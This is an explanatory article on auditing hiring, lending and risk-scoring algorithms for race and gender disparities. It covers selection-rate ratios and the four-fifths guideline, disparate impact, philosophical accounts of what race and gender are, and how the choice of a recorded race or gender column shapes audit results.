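# Auditing algorithms for race and gender disparities: what the categories mean and what the measurements show

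## What an audit for race and gender disparities compares

An automated decision system is software that scores, ranks or selects people, or that advises someone who does. Employers use such systems to search résumés for keywords and to rate video interviews. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan. Many US states and localities help set bail, sentences and parole using risk scores, which estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. An audit is a systematic check of how such a system treats different groups. In an audit for race or gender disparities, the auditor takes the people the system has assessed, groups them by race or gender, and compares what happened to each group.

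The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts the history of COMPAS, the risk score that started much of the academic debate about these comparisons. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, although race was not among the tool's inputs. In the tool's favour, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. Both findings could be true because the first compared how often the tool flagged defendants who did not reoffend, while the second compared how often defendants with the same score reoffended.

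### Five choices

An auditor might report that 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women passed a screening test for a job. To arrive at those figures, the auditor made five choices, each of which could have been different: the system, the people examined, the group labels, the outcome and the comparison.

The system here is the test alone. Suppose that interviewers then see everyone who passed, and hire 20 men and 20 women. An audit of the test finds a gap of 15 percentage points, while an audit of the whole hiring process finds no gap. Both audits are correct, but the gap in the test may still matter to women who failed it.

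The audit covers only people who sat the test. It leaves out people whom the job advertisement put off and people who gave up halfway through the application form. The result also depends on the mix of people who sat the test. Suppose 60 of the 100 women applied in the usual way and 30 of them passed, the same rate as the men. The other 40 came through a recruitment drive aimed at women with little experience, and only 5 of them passed. The total is still 35 of 100. Whether to count those 40 women depends on the purpose of the audit.

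The group labels are the words "man" and "woman", or "Black" and "white", beside each name in the data. The applicant may have ticked a box, or a recruiter may have guessed from a photograph, or software from a first name. Someone also had to draw up the list of options. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, drew up one such list for US employers. In its guidelines on hiring tests, the EEOC (2024) told employers to keep records by sex and for Blacks, American Indians, Asians, Hispanics "regardless of race", and whites other than Hispanic. A Black applicant of Puerto Rican origin fits two of those descriptions, and the list doesn't specify which one to use.

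The outcome compared here is passing the test. It could instead have been the raw score, a job offer, or performance a year into the job. Even the choice between counting passes and counting failures can change how a result looks. If 98 percent of men and 90 percent of women passed an easier test, the women's pass rate would be 0.92 of the men's, which looks reassuring, but women would fail five times as often as men (10 percent compared with 2 percent).

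Finally, the audit here compares the pass rate of all the women with that of all the men. An auditor might instead compare only applicants with the same qualifications, check how often the test is wrong about each group (its error rates), or check whether a given score predicts the same performance in both groups (its calibration).

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

A group's selection rate is the share of its candidates who receive the favourable decision. In the example, the rate is 50/100, or 0.50, for men and 35/100, or 0.35, for women. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70.

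In 1978, the EEOC set a threshold for that ratio in its Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths (0.80) of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning a substantially lower rate of selection. The screening test falls below that threshold. Since 50 men passed, at least 40 women would have had to pass for the test to meet it.

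The EEOC allowed exceptions in both directions, which were needed partly because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. If the example had only 20 men and 20 women, of whom 10 and 7 passed, the ratio would still be 0.70, but on a standard significance test a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in three, even if the screen favoured neither group. With 100 of each and the same pass rates, the figure is about one in thirty. With 10,000 of each, and 5,000 men and 4,200 women passing, the ratio is 0.84, which is above the line, but chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. The guidelines let agencies set aside the first gap and pursue the last, provided that the last mattered in practical as well as statistical terms. Agencies could also discount a gap where special recruiting had made the pool of applicants untypical, as with the 40 women above, and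 could pursue a smaller one where the employer had discouraged members of a group from applying.

Agencies usually looked first at the "bottom line", the guidelines' term for the result of the whole hiring process. If that result showed no adverse impact, the employer did not normally have to defend each test within the process. Exceptions included requirements that courts had already found to be unrelated to the job, such as a minimum height.

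The agency later applied the same arithmetic to software. EEOC's *Select Issues*, guidance on hiring algorithms that was on the agency's website in August 2024, uses the example of a personality test scored by an algorithm. In the example, 48 of 80 white applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants advance, so the rates are 60 and 30 percent and their ratio is one half. The guidance calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", useful for drawing a first inference and for prompting an employer to find out more.

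On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2-1 to rescind these selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, as TrustList reported in *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026). Other agencies may keep using them. The EEOC wrote in a summary of its plan, quoted by the National Law Review before the vote, that the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines. The threshold was a convention for deciding when to look more closely, so rescinding it does not change what a ratio of 0.70 measures.

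### Disparity, disparate treatment and disparate impact

The gap between 0.50 and 0.35 is a disparity, which means a measured difference between groups in outcomes or errors, whether or not it is unfair. US law distinguishes two forms of discrimination, and the gap alone is not enough to prove either.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex for which the law restricts unequal treatment. A firm that marks down women's answers because women wrote them commits disparate treatment, but it can do so without producing a disparity in selection rates. Suppose the women who apply are better prepared than the men, so that 65 of them would pass by the standard applied to men, and the firm marks down enough of them to leave 50. The selection rates are then equal and their ratio is 1.00, but 15 women have lost a place because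 of their sex.

Disparate impact means that a neutral rule burdens one group more and lacks sufficient justification. (Lawyers sometimes use the phrase for the unequal burden alone, which is called "adverse impact" here.) The EEOC divided the analysis into three questions. Does the practice screen out one group disproportionately, as a test of physical agility might screen out women? If so, can the employer show that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity"? If the employer can, is there another test that would predict performance about as well and exclude fewer people from that group? The ratio of 0.70 helps answer only the first question. It would be the same whether a court accepted the screening test or rejected it because a better one was available. The doctrine is in dispute. According to FindLaw, the Justice Department called the guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional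 in a June 2026 opinion. Husch Blackwell reports that former EEOC leaders responded that Supreme Court precedent supports enforcing it.

Investigators have long treated such figures as leads. From 1966, large US companies had to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. On 8 December 2026, the EEOC voted to end this requirement. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the reports were usually not enough to prove discrimination but were often among the first things investigators looked at. Karla Gilbride, a former general counsel of the agency, valued them as a quick way to work out which employers to focus on.

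In their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) reduce the many formal definitions of fairness between groups to three. They hold that none of the three can support a conclusive claim of fairness, because a system can satisfy any one of them and still be blatantly unfair.

### Three questions behind the numbers

The same textbook describes discrimination as wrongful consideration on the basis of group membership, and Barocas and colleagues add that the problem lies as much in what "wrongful" means as in what "on the basis of" means. "Group membership" is also a problem for an auditor, who has to decide what makes someone a member of the group and how to tell whether a given person is one. The auditor also has to decide which difference between the groups would be unfair.

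An auditor can't check whether a race or gender label is correct without some view of what the label describes. If race is a matter of ancestry, for example, a family record could correct the box that an applicant ticked. But if it is a matter of how other people treat someone, the audit may need the recruiter's guess about the applicant's race, even if that guess is mistaken.

Which differences look unfair also depends on what a group is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a bank that refuses a Black applicant, approves a white one, and explains that the Black applicant's income was lower. If income is separate from race, the two applicants were not alike, and the different decisions are no evidence of unfairness. But if income is partly constitutive of race, meaning that it is part of what race is and not merely correlated with it, the applicants may have been alike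 in the sense that matters for fairness.

The encyclopedia's other example, from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, is software that predicts who will succeed as a programmer. Its data don't include anyone's sex, and it learns that a mathematics degree predicts success. To apply this to the screening test, suppose that 60 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women studied mathematics, and that the test passes 70 percent of mathematics graduates and 20 percent of everyone else, regardless of sex.

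| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics graduates | 42 of 60 | 21 of 30 | 1.00 |
| Everyone else | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 | 1.00 |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |

An auditor who treats sex and a mathematics degree as separate traits will compare men and women with the same degree status, find a ratio of 1.00, and conclude that sex made no difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reject that conclusion, even if they accepted every number in the table. Society steers men into mathematics and women away from it. If being a man consists partly in being likely to study mathematics, then a screen that rewards the degree is responding to sex, although its data doesn't record sex.

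### A strong challenge and a modest one

That objection rests on a form of social constructionism, the view that race or gender exists because of social practices and not because of biology alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a strong and a modest conclusion about audits that people might draw from this view. The strong conclusion is that any measure that defines group membership by a label in the data rests on a mistake about what race and sex are, so a finding of parity shows nothing about fairness between real social groups. The modest conclusion is that every such measure relies on a contested account of race or sex, which anyone drawing conclusions from the measure should state and defend.

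The strong claim depends on two premises. The first is that racial inequalities are part of what race is, which goes further than saying that society has made racial groups unequal, as almost any auditor would accept. The second is that a label cannot stand in for something of that kind, which looks doubtful. A label can pick out the right people without describing what makes them members, much as a passport number identifies a citizen without explaining citizenship. If being Black in the United States consists partly in occupying a subordinate social position, a ticked box may still identify most of the people who occupy it, and counting how many of them a bank turned down measures something real. A defender of the strong claim could reply that one box groups together people whose positions differ a great deal, but that is a reason to use better labels and does not make the count worthless.

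The challenge is more serious for adjusted figures, such as the 1.00 in the table. To calculate them, the auditor not only uses a label to find people but also assumes that other traits can be held fixed while sex alone varies. Fabian Beigang's proposal, which the encyclopedia discusses, relies on the same assumption. It would test for fairness on matched pairs of people who are similar in everything except the protected attribute. Someone who believes that a mathematics degree or a low income is part of the attribute will say that no such pair exists, or that the matching has removed some of what the audit was supposed to detect. Not everyone who studies discrimination accepts this objection. Naftali Weinberger argues that causal tests are still valid if they focus on the signals of race or sex.

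The modest claim is much harder to reject, but it may be empty for the same reason. An auditor could add a stock paragraph on social construction to every audit and change nothing else. The claim matters when a different account of the group would change the result. In the example, the ratio of 0.70 is fairly robust, since people who disagree about what a woman is may still classify the same hundred applicants as women. The ratio of 1.00 is not, because it measures fairness on one account of sex but not on the other. An auditor who reports 1.00 therefore has to justify treating the degree as separate from sex. One who reports 0.70 has less to justify, but still has to say who counted as a woman and who decided.

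## Philosophical accounts of race and gender

Philosophers disagree about what race and gender are, and therefore about what would make a label in an auditor's data correct. The three main positions on race are population naturalism, which holds that races are biological populations with different ancestry; scepticism, which holds that races don't exist; and social constructionism, which holds that races exist because societies create them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, all three reject the older theory that every member of a race, and nobody else, inherits an essence that explains how people of that race think and behave.

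Philosophers disagree about whether being a woman depends on a person's body, social position, sense of self or behaviour, and whether the word "woman" has only one meaning. Hardly anyone denies that there are women and men, whereas philosophers do dispute whether races exist.

### Races as biological populations

Population naturalists concede that no gene is found in every member of a race and in nobody else, but they note that the same is true of species. Philip Kitcher observes that no genetic feature separates one species of mosquito from another. Biologists tell species apart by reproductive isolation, which is a matter of degree, and they keep the concept of species because it is useful. Blurred boundaries alone therefore do not show that human races are unreal.

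Robin Andreasen defines races as branches of the human family tree. Each race is a series of breeding populations with a common origin, which formed when groups of early humans became isolated from one another. These branches don't match the groups that people ordinarily call races. On this tree, northeast Asians are closer to Europeans than to southeast Asians, and the number of races falls from nine to one as the researcher looks further back in time. Andreasen replies that everyday classification is no tidier, since the US census once left Asian Indians out of its Asian category. But that example may better support the view that races are social, because scholars usually cite the census's changing list as evidence for that view.

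Quayshawn Spencer starts from a common way Americans talk about race, which follows the list kept by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets racial categories for federal data. Spencer argues that Americans' reports of their own race fit this list, and that the list corresponds to five continental populations that geneticists have identified. Spencer counts something as biologically real if successful biology uses it, and so counts races in the OMB's sense as real. Spencer accepts that Americans use the word "race" in other senses too.

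The main objection is that the researcher chooses the number five. Genetic differences between populations are continuous, and a computer program will sort people into as many clusters as the researcher requests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requesting four clusters produces European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups, while requesting two leaves only the African and Amerindian ones. Defenders answer that biologists also have to decide where one species ends and another begins, and that such a decision can be good if the resulting groups are useful.

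Michael Hardimon (2012) makes a weaker biological claim, describing "minimalist" race as a correlation between how people look and where their ancestors came from. It implies nothing about intelligence or behaviour, and members of a race need not share any set of intrinsic properties. The concept keeps the core of the ordinary idea of race without ranking the races. An obvious objection is that minimalist race can't explain why race affects anyone's chances of getting a loan. Hardimon has a separate concept for that purpose, "socialrace", which covers the groups that people in racist societies mistake for biological ones.

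An audit based on the biological accounts would have to record ancestry, from DNA or family history, and on Hardimon's account visible features as well. That could be the right choice for software that searches for bone marrow donors, since, as Ian Hacking notes, an African American patient is more likely to find a match among African American donors than among white ones. It is less suitable for a bank, because two brothers with the same ancestry may look different enough for a loan officer to treat them differently, and a column for ancestry would not show the difference. Spencer and Hardimon could both accept the bank's auditor recording something else, since both allow for more than one concept of race.

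### Scepticism about race, and why a sceptic can still audit

Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack argue that the word "race" doesn't refer to anything. Appiah rejects racialism, the doctrine that inherited characteristics divide human beings into a small number of races, and that the members of each share traits they don't share with anyone else. Hazlett uses the same doctrine in *The Metaphysics of Race* to state what a biological realist has to defend.

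Zack argues against each possible biological foundation for race. If species don't have essences, races can't have them either. Skin, hair and bone vary gradually from place to place, without the breaks that separate races would need. Blood types vary independently of skin colour. Parents pass on genes for specific traits, not for a general racial character. People with a common ancestor may share genes, but those genes need not accompany the visible traits associated with race.

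Appiah and Zack then argue that the concept doesn't fit the groups people usually call races. Only a group that had married within itself for many generations could have a distinctive inheritance of this kind. The Amish might have one, though few people would call them a race, but Black and white Americans don't. Appiah and Zack conclude that people should stop using the concept.

Critics reply that this standard is too high, since a biologist who demanded sharp boundaries would have to give up species too. Paul Taylor, a constructionist, adds that "race" clearly refers to the people whom American society assigns to racial categories. The sceptic can answer with a comparison from Hazlett's chapter. In the early modern period, people in Europe and North America executed about 50,000 supposed witches. The accusations and deaths were real, but nobody concludes that the victims were witches.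 Likewise, the sceptic says, calling people Black or white doesn't make them members of a race.

The comparison also shows why a sceptic has reason to audit. A historian who doesn't believe in witches can still compare how courts treated people accused of witchcraft with how they treated everyone else. Likewise, an auditor can compare applicants whom a bank's staff took to be Black with applicants whom they took to be white. The calculation is the same whether or not races exist, and if the bank turned people down because of the label, that is still unjust. Adam Hochman similarly argues, in an article that Brewminate republished, that race is not real but that racialization, the process of treating groups as races, is real and produces "racialized groups". Appiah has moved partly towards this view and now accepts that racial labels create genuine social identities. These depend on other people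 applying the label, on the people labelled identifying with it, and on treatment that follows from it.

A credit model that never receives a name or a photograph doesn't classify anyone as Black, which complicates the sceptic's audit. But teachers, employers and landlords may have classified an applicant as Black for decades, and their treatment may have affected the income and credit history that the model scores. The sceptic's audit would therefore have to record how other people generally classify each applicant. A family tree might show that those people were wrong about an applicant's ancestors, but it could not correct the record, because the sceptic thinks there is no further fact about the applicant's race.

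### Thin and thick constructionism

Constructionists agree with the sceptics about biology but think races are real in the way that marriages and castes are. They disagree about how much of society a definition of race should include.

On the thin view, society sorts people by ancestry and by surface features such as skin colour and hair, and belonging to a race means only being sorted into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Charles Mills, Robert Gooding-Williams and Lucius Outlaw among those who hold this view. Poverty and police harassment are then effects of a person's race rather than part of what race is. Some constructionists emphasise that people with the same label come to share experiences, such as trouble hailing a taxi in New York, but these experiences are still effects of the label.

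On the thick view, social position is part of what race is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Sex and Gender* makes the same distinction for gender, between causal and constitutive construction. Something is causally constructed if social forces bring it about, and constitutively constructed if any definition of it has to mention social facts. For example, loneliness may be an effect of being a widow, while the death of a spouse is part of being one.

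Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) gives a thick account of race, defining races as racialized groups. A group is racialized when its members meet three conditions. Other people see or imagine them as having bodily features, and take those features as evidence of ancestry in a certain region. The ideas that prevail in that society mark people with those features as suited to social positions that are in fact subordinate or privileged. Being marked in this way plays a role in their actual subordination or privilege. On this definition, whites are a race because privilege counts as well as subordination. Italians and the Irish used to be races in the United States but no longer are.

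Haslanger argues that a theory opposed to racism needs a concept that identifies who is subject to a particular kind of injustice, and that this concept does so. Haslanger doesn't claim that it is what people ordinarily mean by "race". Chike Jeffers objects that if hierarchy is part of race, an equal society would have no Black people in it. Jeffers believes that Black people could keep a valuable culture and identity after the hierarchy had gone. Haslanger accepts that there would be no races in such a society, but says that groups based on ancestry and appearance could survive, and would call them ethnicities.

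On a thin constructionist view, an auditor needs to record the category society assigns to each person, and can then treat income, schooling and arrests as separate facts. For Haslanger, the category matters because of the social standing that goes with it, but her definition requires only that people be subordinate or privileged "along some dimension". It doesn't make any particular income part of being Black, so a rich banker can still count as Black if race disadvantages the banker in some other way. The claim that an auditor can't separate race from income requires a further premise, such as Lily Hu's thick constructivism, which holds that the social regularities attached to a race are part of what that race is.

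### When ancestry, appearance and self-description conflict

For most people the accounts give the same answer. In *Blackness Visible* (1998), Mills tested them on people for whom the usual criteria conflict. One character is a man with dark skin and known African ancestry who thinks of himself as white and writes "white" on official forms. The table adds two versions of another case, a woman who looks white but had a Black great-grandmother. The ancestry column uses the American "one-drop" rule, under which any African ancestry made a person Black.

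| | Ancestry, by the one-drop rule | What other people see | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark-skinned man who writes "white" | Black | Black | White |
| Woman whose ancestry nobody knows | Black | White | White |
| Woman who knows her ancestry and hides it | Black | White | White in public |

A thin constructionist who thinks the woman's society follows the one-drop rule will say that she is Black and that everyone around her is mistaken. This makes sense of the idea that people can "pass" as white, since passing requires something to conceal. On Haslanger's definition, she is white as long as her neighbours see her that way and she benefits from it. If they learn about her great-grandmother, begin to imagine African features in her face, and shut her out, the thin constructionist will say that they have discovered her race, while on Haslanger's definition they have changed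 it. A population geneticist would find mostly European ancestry both before and after. A sceptic would describe the same events but deny that there is any further fact about her race.

Saying that he is white does not make the man white under any of these accounts. If he applies for a job in person, a recruiter who discriminates against Black applicants will probably discriminate against him. An audit that relies on the form will put him in the wrong group to detect that discrimination.

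A few such people can change the result of an audit. Suppose a recruiter interviews 200 applicants, perceives 40 as Black and passes 14 of them, and perceives the other 160 as white and passes 80. The selection rates are 35 and 50 percent, and their ratio is 0.70. Suppose also that 10 of the 160 describe themselves as Black, and that 5 of those 10 passed. If applicants are grouped by self-description, 19 of 50 Black applicants passed (38 percent) and 75 of 150 white applicants passed (50 percent), so the ratio is 0.76. The gap is smaller because the Black group includes ten people whom the recruiter treated as white. The 0.70 ratio is better for auditing the recruiter's own conduct, while 0.76 measures how applicants who consider themselves Black fared.

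The accounts also disagree about whether travel can change a person's race. Michael Root notes that a person whom Americans classify as Black would probably not count as Black in Brazil, because the two societies have different rules. On the biological accounts, the person's race is the same in both countries. Root holds that race is specific to a society's institutions, and Haslanger defines race relative to a context, so for both of them the same person may be Black in Chicago and not in São Paulo. Social categories often vary by place in this way. For example, a nineteen-year-old can be old enough to buy alcohol in one country and too young in another.

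A company that uses the same hiring software in both cities therefore can't assume that "Black" describes the same group in both sets of records. To audit how a recruiter in São Paulo treats the traveller, the company needs the Brazilian classification. But if the software scores the traveller's American school record, the American classification matters too, because the traveller went to school under it.

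### Women as adult human females

Many people use "sex" and "gender" interchangeably. Feminist philosophers have often separated them, using "sex" for bodily features such as chromosomes and reproductive organs, and "gender" for social ones. Their reason was political: they wanted to counter arguments that biology justified denying women rights. In 1889, for example, the biologists Geddes and Thompson argued that women's metabolism made them passive and uninterested in politics, so giving them political rights would be pointless. If the differences came from upbringing and treatment instead, society could change them.

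Alex Byrne thinks that argument, whatever its merits, doesn't show that women are a social category. *Are women adult human females?* (Byrne, 2020) answers yes. Byrne notes that dictionaries suggest this, and argues that "woman" is a biological category, like "amphibian", not a social one, like "widow" or "police officer". The view also fits how people talk about imaginary societies. If someone describes an island where females rule and males serve them, most listeners will say that women rule the island, not that the females there have become men.

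In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, Robin Dembroff (2020) disputes the assumptions behind Byrne's argument. In Dembroff's reconstruction, the argument begins with the premise that only one meaning of "woman" is relevant to the philosophical question. If the word also has a social meaning, evidence that it sometimes means "adult human female" can't rule out the social one. Byrne's account also implies that trans women, who were classified as male at birth and identify as women, are not women. Byrne's critics treat that as a reason to reject the account, though a defender can reply that being unwelcome doesn't make a definition false.

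An auditor who accepted Byrne's account would record sex. Sex is the relevant fact for software that recommends doses of a drug that male and female bodies process differently. Recruiters, however, rarely know an applicant's chromosomes and respond to a name, a voice or a face. If they reject a man because they think he is a woman, the audit will still record him as male. Byrne can accept this, because his account concerns what women are rather than whom recruiters mistreat.

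### Haslanger's definition of a woman

Haslanger defines a woman by social position. A person S is a woman if and only if:

1. other people regularly see or imagine S as having bodily features that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction;
2. in the dominant ideology of S's society, having these features marks S as someone who ought to occupy certain social positions, and those positions are in fact subordinate;
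3. meeting these two conditions plays a role in S's systematic subordination, in at least one respect.

The definition of a man is the same, except that "male" replaces "female" and privilege replaces subordination. The appearance condition concerns what others believe, so a person with a male body whom everyone takes to be female can be a woman. The ideology condition concerns ideas, such as a belief that mothers don't belong in demanding jobs. The subordination condition requires those ideas to have done some harm. A woman can meet it without being badly off overall, for example if she is wealthy but her colleagues ignore her because of her sex.

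Haslanger also defines gender relative to context, so that a person may "function as a woman" in one setting but not in another. This definition allows for cases in which a usual advantage fails. For example, being male generally benefits Black men in the United States, but it also makes them targets of police violence. According to Haslanger, a Black man in such an encounter is not socially positioned as a man, though he isn't positioned as a woman either.

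Some females may escape subordination altogether, and the definition implies that they aren't women. Haslanger grants this but replies that the definition is meant to identify a group that feminism should help, and that for this purpose unsubordinated females "are not the ones who matter". The reply works only for someone who shares that purpose. Anyone who wants to know what people ordinarily mean by "woman" will still regard an unsubordinated female as a counterexample.

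Applying Haslanger's subordination condition literally would make an audit circular. Suppose an applicant counts as a woman in a hiring process only if the process puts her at a disadvantage. The audit will then find that every woman was disadvantaged, however fair the process was, because applicants who were not disadvantaged do not count as women. A sensible auditor would record only whether people see each applicant as female, and would rely on other evidence for the claim that society subordinates people seen as female. The same applies to her definition of race.

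### Jenkins's objection and the identity account

Katharine Jenkins accepts much of this account but argues in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that it excludes some trans women. She applies Haslanger's definition to four situations a trans woman might be in.

| Situation | Does she function as a woman, on Haslanger's definition? |
|---|---|
| She keeps her identity private, and others take her to be a man | No |
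| She presents as a woman, but others see a man pretending | No, even if they subordinate her |
| She presents as a woman, and others accept this because they believe she has female bodily features | Yes, if they subordinate her on that basis |
| She presents as a woman, and others accept this whatever they believe about her body | No, even if they subordinate her as a woman |

Haslanger's definition requires others to see a woman as female "regularly and for the most part". It therefore includes only those trans women whom other people usually believe to have female bodies. Haslanger's reply about unsubordinated females does not justify excluding the others, since trans women often suffer severe oppression and feminism has every reason to care about them.

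Haslanger could reply that the definition describes an oppressive system without endorsing it. If people in that system don't treat some trans women as women, an accurate description has to include that. Jenkins agrees that this would be a good defence if the theory gave equal weight to another sense of "woman" that included every trans woman. But Haslanger makes social position the central sense and explains the others in terms of it, so some trans women would be women only in a secondary sense. Haslanger does write that other definitions may suit other purposes, and offers to give up the word "woman" to anyone determined to have it. This narrows the dispute to which sense feminists should put first.

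Another possible reply changes the condition about appearance, so that a woman is someone whom others subordinate because they believe she identifies as a woman. This would include the trans woman whose friends accept her without regard to her body, but not the one who keeps her identity private. Jenkins concludes that any definition based on how others treat people will leave someone out.

Jenkins assumes, without arguing for it, that trans women are women, so the objection won't persuade Byrne. Kirkland (2019), in *Feminist Aims and a Trans-Inclusive Definition of "Woman"*, tries to supply part of the missing argument. Kirkland argues that denying trans people's identities strengthens cultural ideas that contribute to sexual violence against women generally, and that excluding trans women therefore works against feminism's aims.

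Jenkins's solution is to use two concepts of gender and give neither priority. Gender as class is close to Haslanger's account and concerns how others position a person. Gender as identity concerns what Jenkins calls an internal "map". A person has a female gender identity if that map would guide someone whom society classes as a woman through the social and material realities typical of women. This doesn't require feminine behaviour. A woman who is happy with her unshaven legs may still be aware that she is breaking a norm for women that she takes to apply to her, whereas a man with equally hairy legs has no such awareness. The norms must be real, so someone who believed that femininity consisted of wearing green socks, and knew of no actual norm for women, would not have a female gender identity in this sense.

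Andler (2017), in *Gender Identity and Exclusion*, replies that this account excludes some trans women too. Andler argues that, on the maps typical of people whom society classes as women or as men, a body feels whole only if all its parts match one sex. Some trans people feel at home in bodies that don't match in this way. The trans man Buck Angel, for example, came to value having a vagina and rejected the idea that being a man required a penis. Andler adds that some people who aren't women have the map typical of people classed as women, because others have treated them as women for years. Bogardus objects more generally that being a woman is different from identifying as one, whatever being a woman turns out to mean. Jenkins can reply that this assumes a single sense of "woman", which is the point in dispute.

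Jenkins's employment example shows why an audit might need both concepts. An employer who rejects a candidate for being a woman is responding to how the candidate appears, whatever the candidate's identity. To study the employer's decisions, an auditor would record how the employer perceived each candidate. But a woman might never apply for a senior post because she has absorbed the idea that women don't lead, in which case she is responding to how she sees herself. To study who applied, the auditor would need to ask people how they identify, including those who didn't apply.

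### Performance and multiple meanings

Judith Butler, the philosopher who wrote *Gender Trouble* (1990), holds that gender is something people do, rather than a position or an inner map. People produce gender by repeating gestures and ways of dressing and speaking, under norms that carry penalties for getting them wrong. The repetition creates the impression that a feminine or masculine nature lies behind it. Butler can support this view by pointing out that parents and schoolmates police feminine behaviour closely, which they would not have to do if it simply expressed what women are. According to Haslanger, Butler also worries that any definition of "woman" will favour some women, marginalise others and reinforce the current norms.

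The main difficulty is that a theory of how people maintain gender doesn't determine who belongs to which group. A woman who ignores every feminine norm is still a woman to most people, including those who discriminate against her. Some trans people report having a sense of their gender years before they acted on it. Haslanger accepts that a definition will leave someone out, but thinks theorists should openly choose one for stated purposes rather than do without one.

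An auditor who followed Butler would record the signs of gender a person gave on a particular occasion and how others read them. An applicant might seem to be a man in a written application signed "Alex" and a woman in a video interview the next day. The audit would need an entry for each stage, and a difference between the entries would not be an error. Butler's worry about definitions also applies to the audit, since a form that allows only "man" and "woman" repeats the norm that everyone must be one or the other.

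Talia Bettcher argues that gender terms such as "woman" have more than one meaning. In mainstream use, "woman" carries assumptions about the body. In many trans communities, Bettcher observes, the way people dress and present themselves shows how they wish others to treat them, not what their genitals are like, and people generally start from what each person says about their own gender. When a trans woman in such a community says that she is a woman, she is using the word correctly in that community's sense, and she doesn't have to present herself as a borderline case of the mainstream concept.

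One could object that this makes the public dispute merely verbal. If each side speaks truly in its own sense, they have nothing to disagree about, yet they plainly think they do. The best answer is that they have a real disagreement about which meaning people ought to use, in law and medicine for example, and a dictionary can't resolve it.

In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) adapt Bettcher's idea to measuring discrimination. They use "woman" to refer to gender identity unless they say otherwise, and use separate terms, such as "perceived gender" and "gender as social position", where another aspect matters. They cite a parallel argument that perceived race is the relevant kind for racial profiling and self-identified race for public health statistics. An audit that took this approach might have two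 entries for the same applicant, "man" for what the recruiter perceived and "woman" for what she says she is, and the auditor would have no reason to change either entry to match the other.

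## How race and gender are recorded

A file of job applicants usually has one column for race and one for sex or gender, with a single entry per person in each. Someone decided what each entry would describe, who would supply it and which values it could take. An auditor depends on those decisions but often has no record of them.

### From a concept to a column

Social scientists treat recording race and gender as a measurement problem. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to automated systems. A researcher first states the concept to be measured, such as social class, then chooses an observable indicator of it, such as income. Next, the researcher checks how well the indicator captures the concept. For example, income would understate the social class of an artist with inherited wealth and low earnings.

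Even measuring height requires assumptions about error. If *h* is a person's true height, a measurement is *h* + *e*, where *e* is the error. When the errors average out to zero, the mean of many measurements approaches *h*. But on dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. Because these errors depend on gender, the profiles exaggerate the average height difference between men and women, and collecting more profiles won't correct this. Errors in a race column likewise bias comparisons, even in a large dataset, if they are more common in one group or among people who received one decision.

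An accurate indicator can also measure the wrong thing. Some US health systems use software to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted how much each patient would cost. Black patients had cost less than white patients with similar needs because they had less access to care. Only 18 percent of the patients one such model selected were Black.

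Jacobs and Wallach distinguish reliability, which means getting the same answer when nothing has changed, from validity, which means measuring the right thing. A New York teacher's effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year, which suggests the score was unreliable. A race column can be perfectly reliable but invalid for a particular audit if it records ancestry and the audit is about how a recruiter perceived people's race.

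One test of a measure's validity is whether it agrees with another measure of the same concept, but the test is only as good as the other measure. If a manager guessed each employee's race and the payroll office copied the guesses, the two files would agree completely, but that would not be evidence that the guesses were right.

Some research traditions require researchers to agree on a single understanding of a concept before measuring it, but there is no such agreement about race or gender. Jacobs and Wallach think it is more practical to require researchers to state which understanding they are using.

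### Matching the record to the question

*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) adapts a list from the sociologist Wendy Roth, who separates several things that researchers call "race" and matches each to the outcomes it can help explain. The right-hand column below lists audit questions based on those matches.

| What the column records | How someone collects it | Audit question it suits |
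|---|---|---|
| Racial identity: what a person considers themselves to be | An open question with no list of answers | Did an advertisement put off people who think of themselves as Black? |
| Self-classification: the box a person ticks | A form with fixed options | Do selection rates differ between the groups in official statistics? |
| Observed race, from appearance | An observer's first impression | Do security staff stop some shoppers more than others? |
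| Observed race, from interaction | An observer's judgement after hearing a name, accent or language | Did an interviewer favour white candidates? |
| Reflected race: what a person thinks others take them to be | "What race do most people think you are?" | Do people who expect to be treated as Black report more discrimination? |
| Phenotype: physical appearance | A scale of skin colour, or a description of hair or features | Does face-recognition software fail more often on darker skin? |

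The best record for auditing an interviewer is the race the interviewer took each applicant to be. Employers are least likely to have this record, because applicants report their own race on forms but interviewers seldom write down their impressions. The auditor could ask interviewers to start writing them down, though that might change how they behave. Or the auditor could show recordings of the interviews to other people and ask for their impressions, which might differ from the interviewer's. Hanna and colleagues recommend collecting more than one measure where possible.

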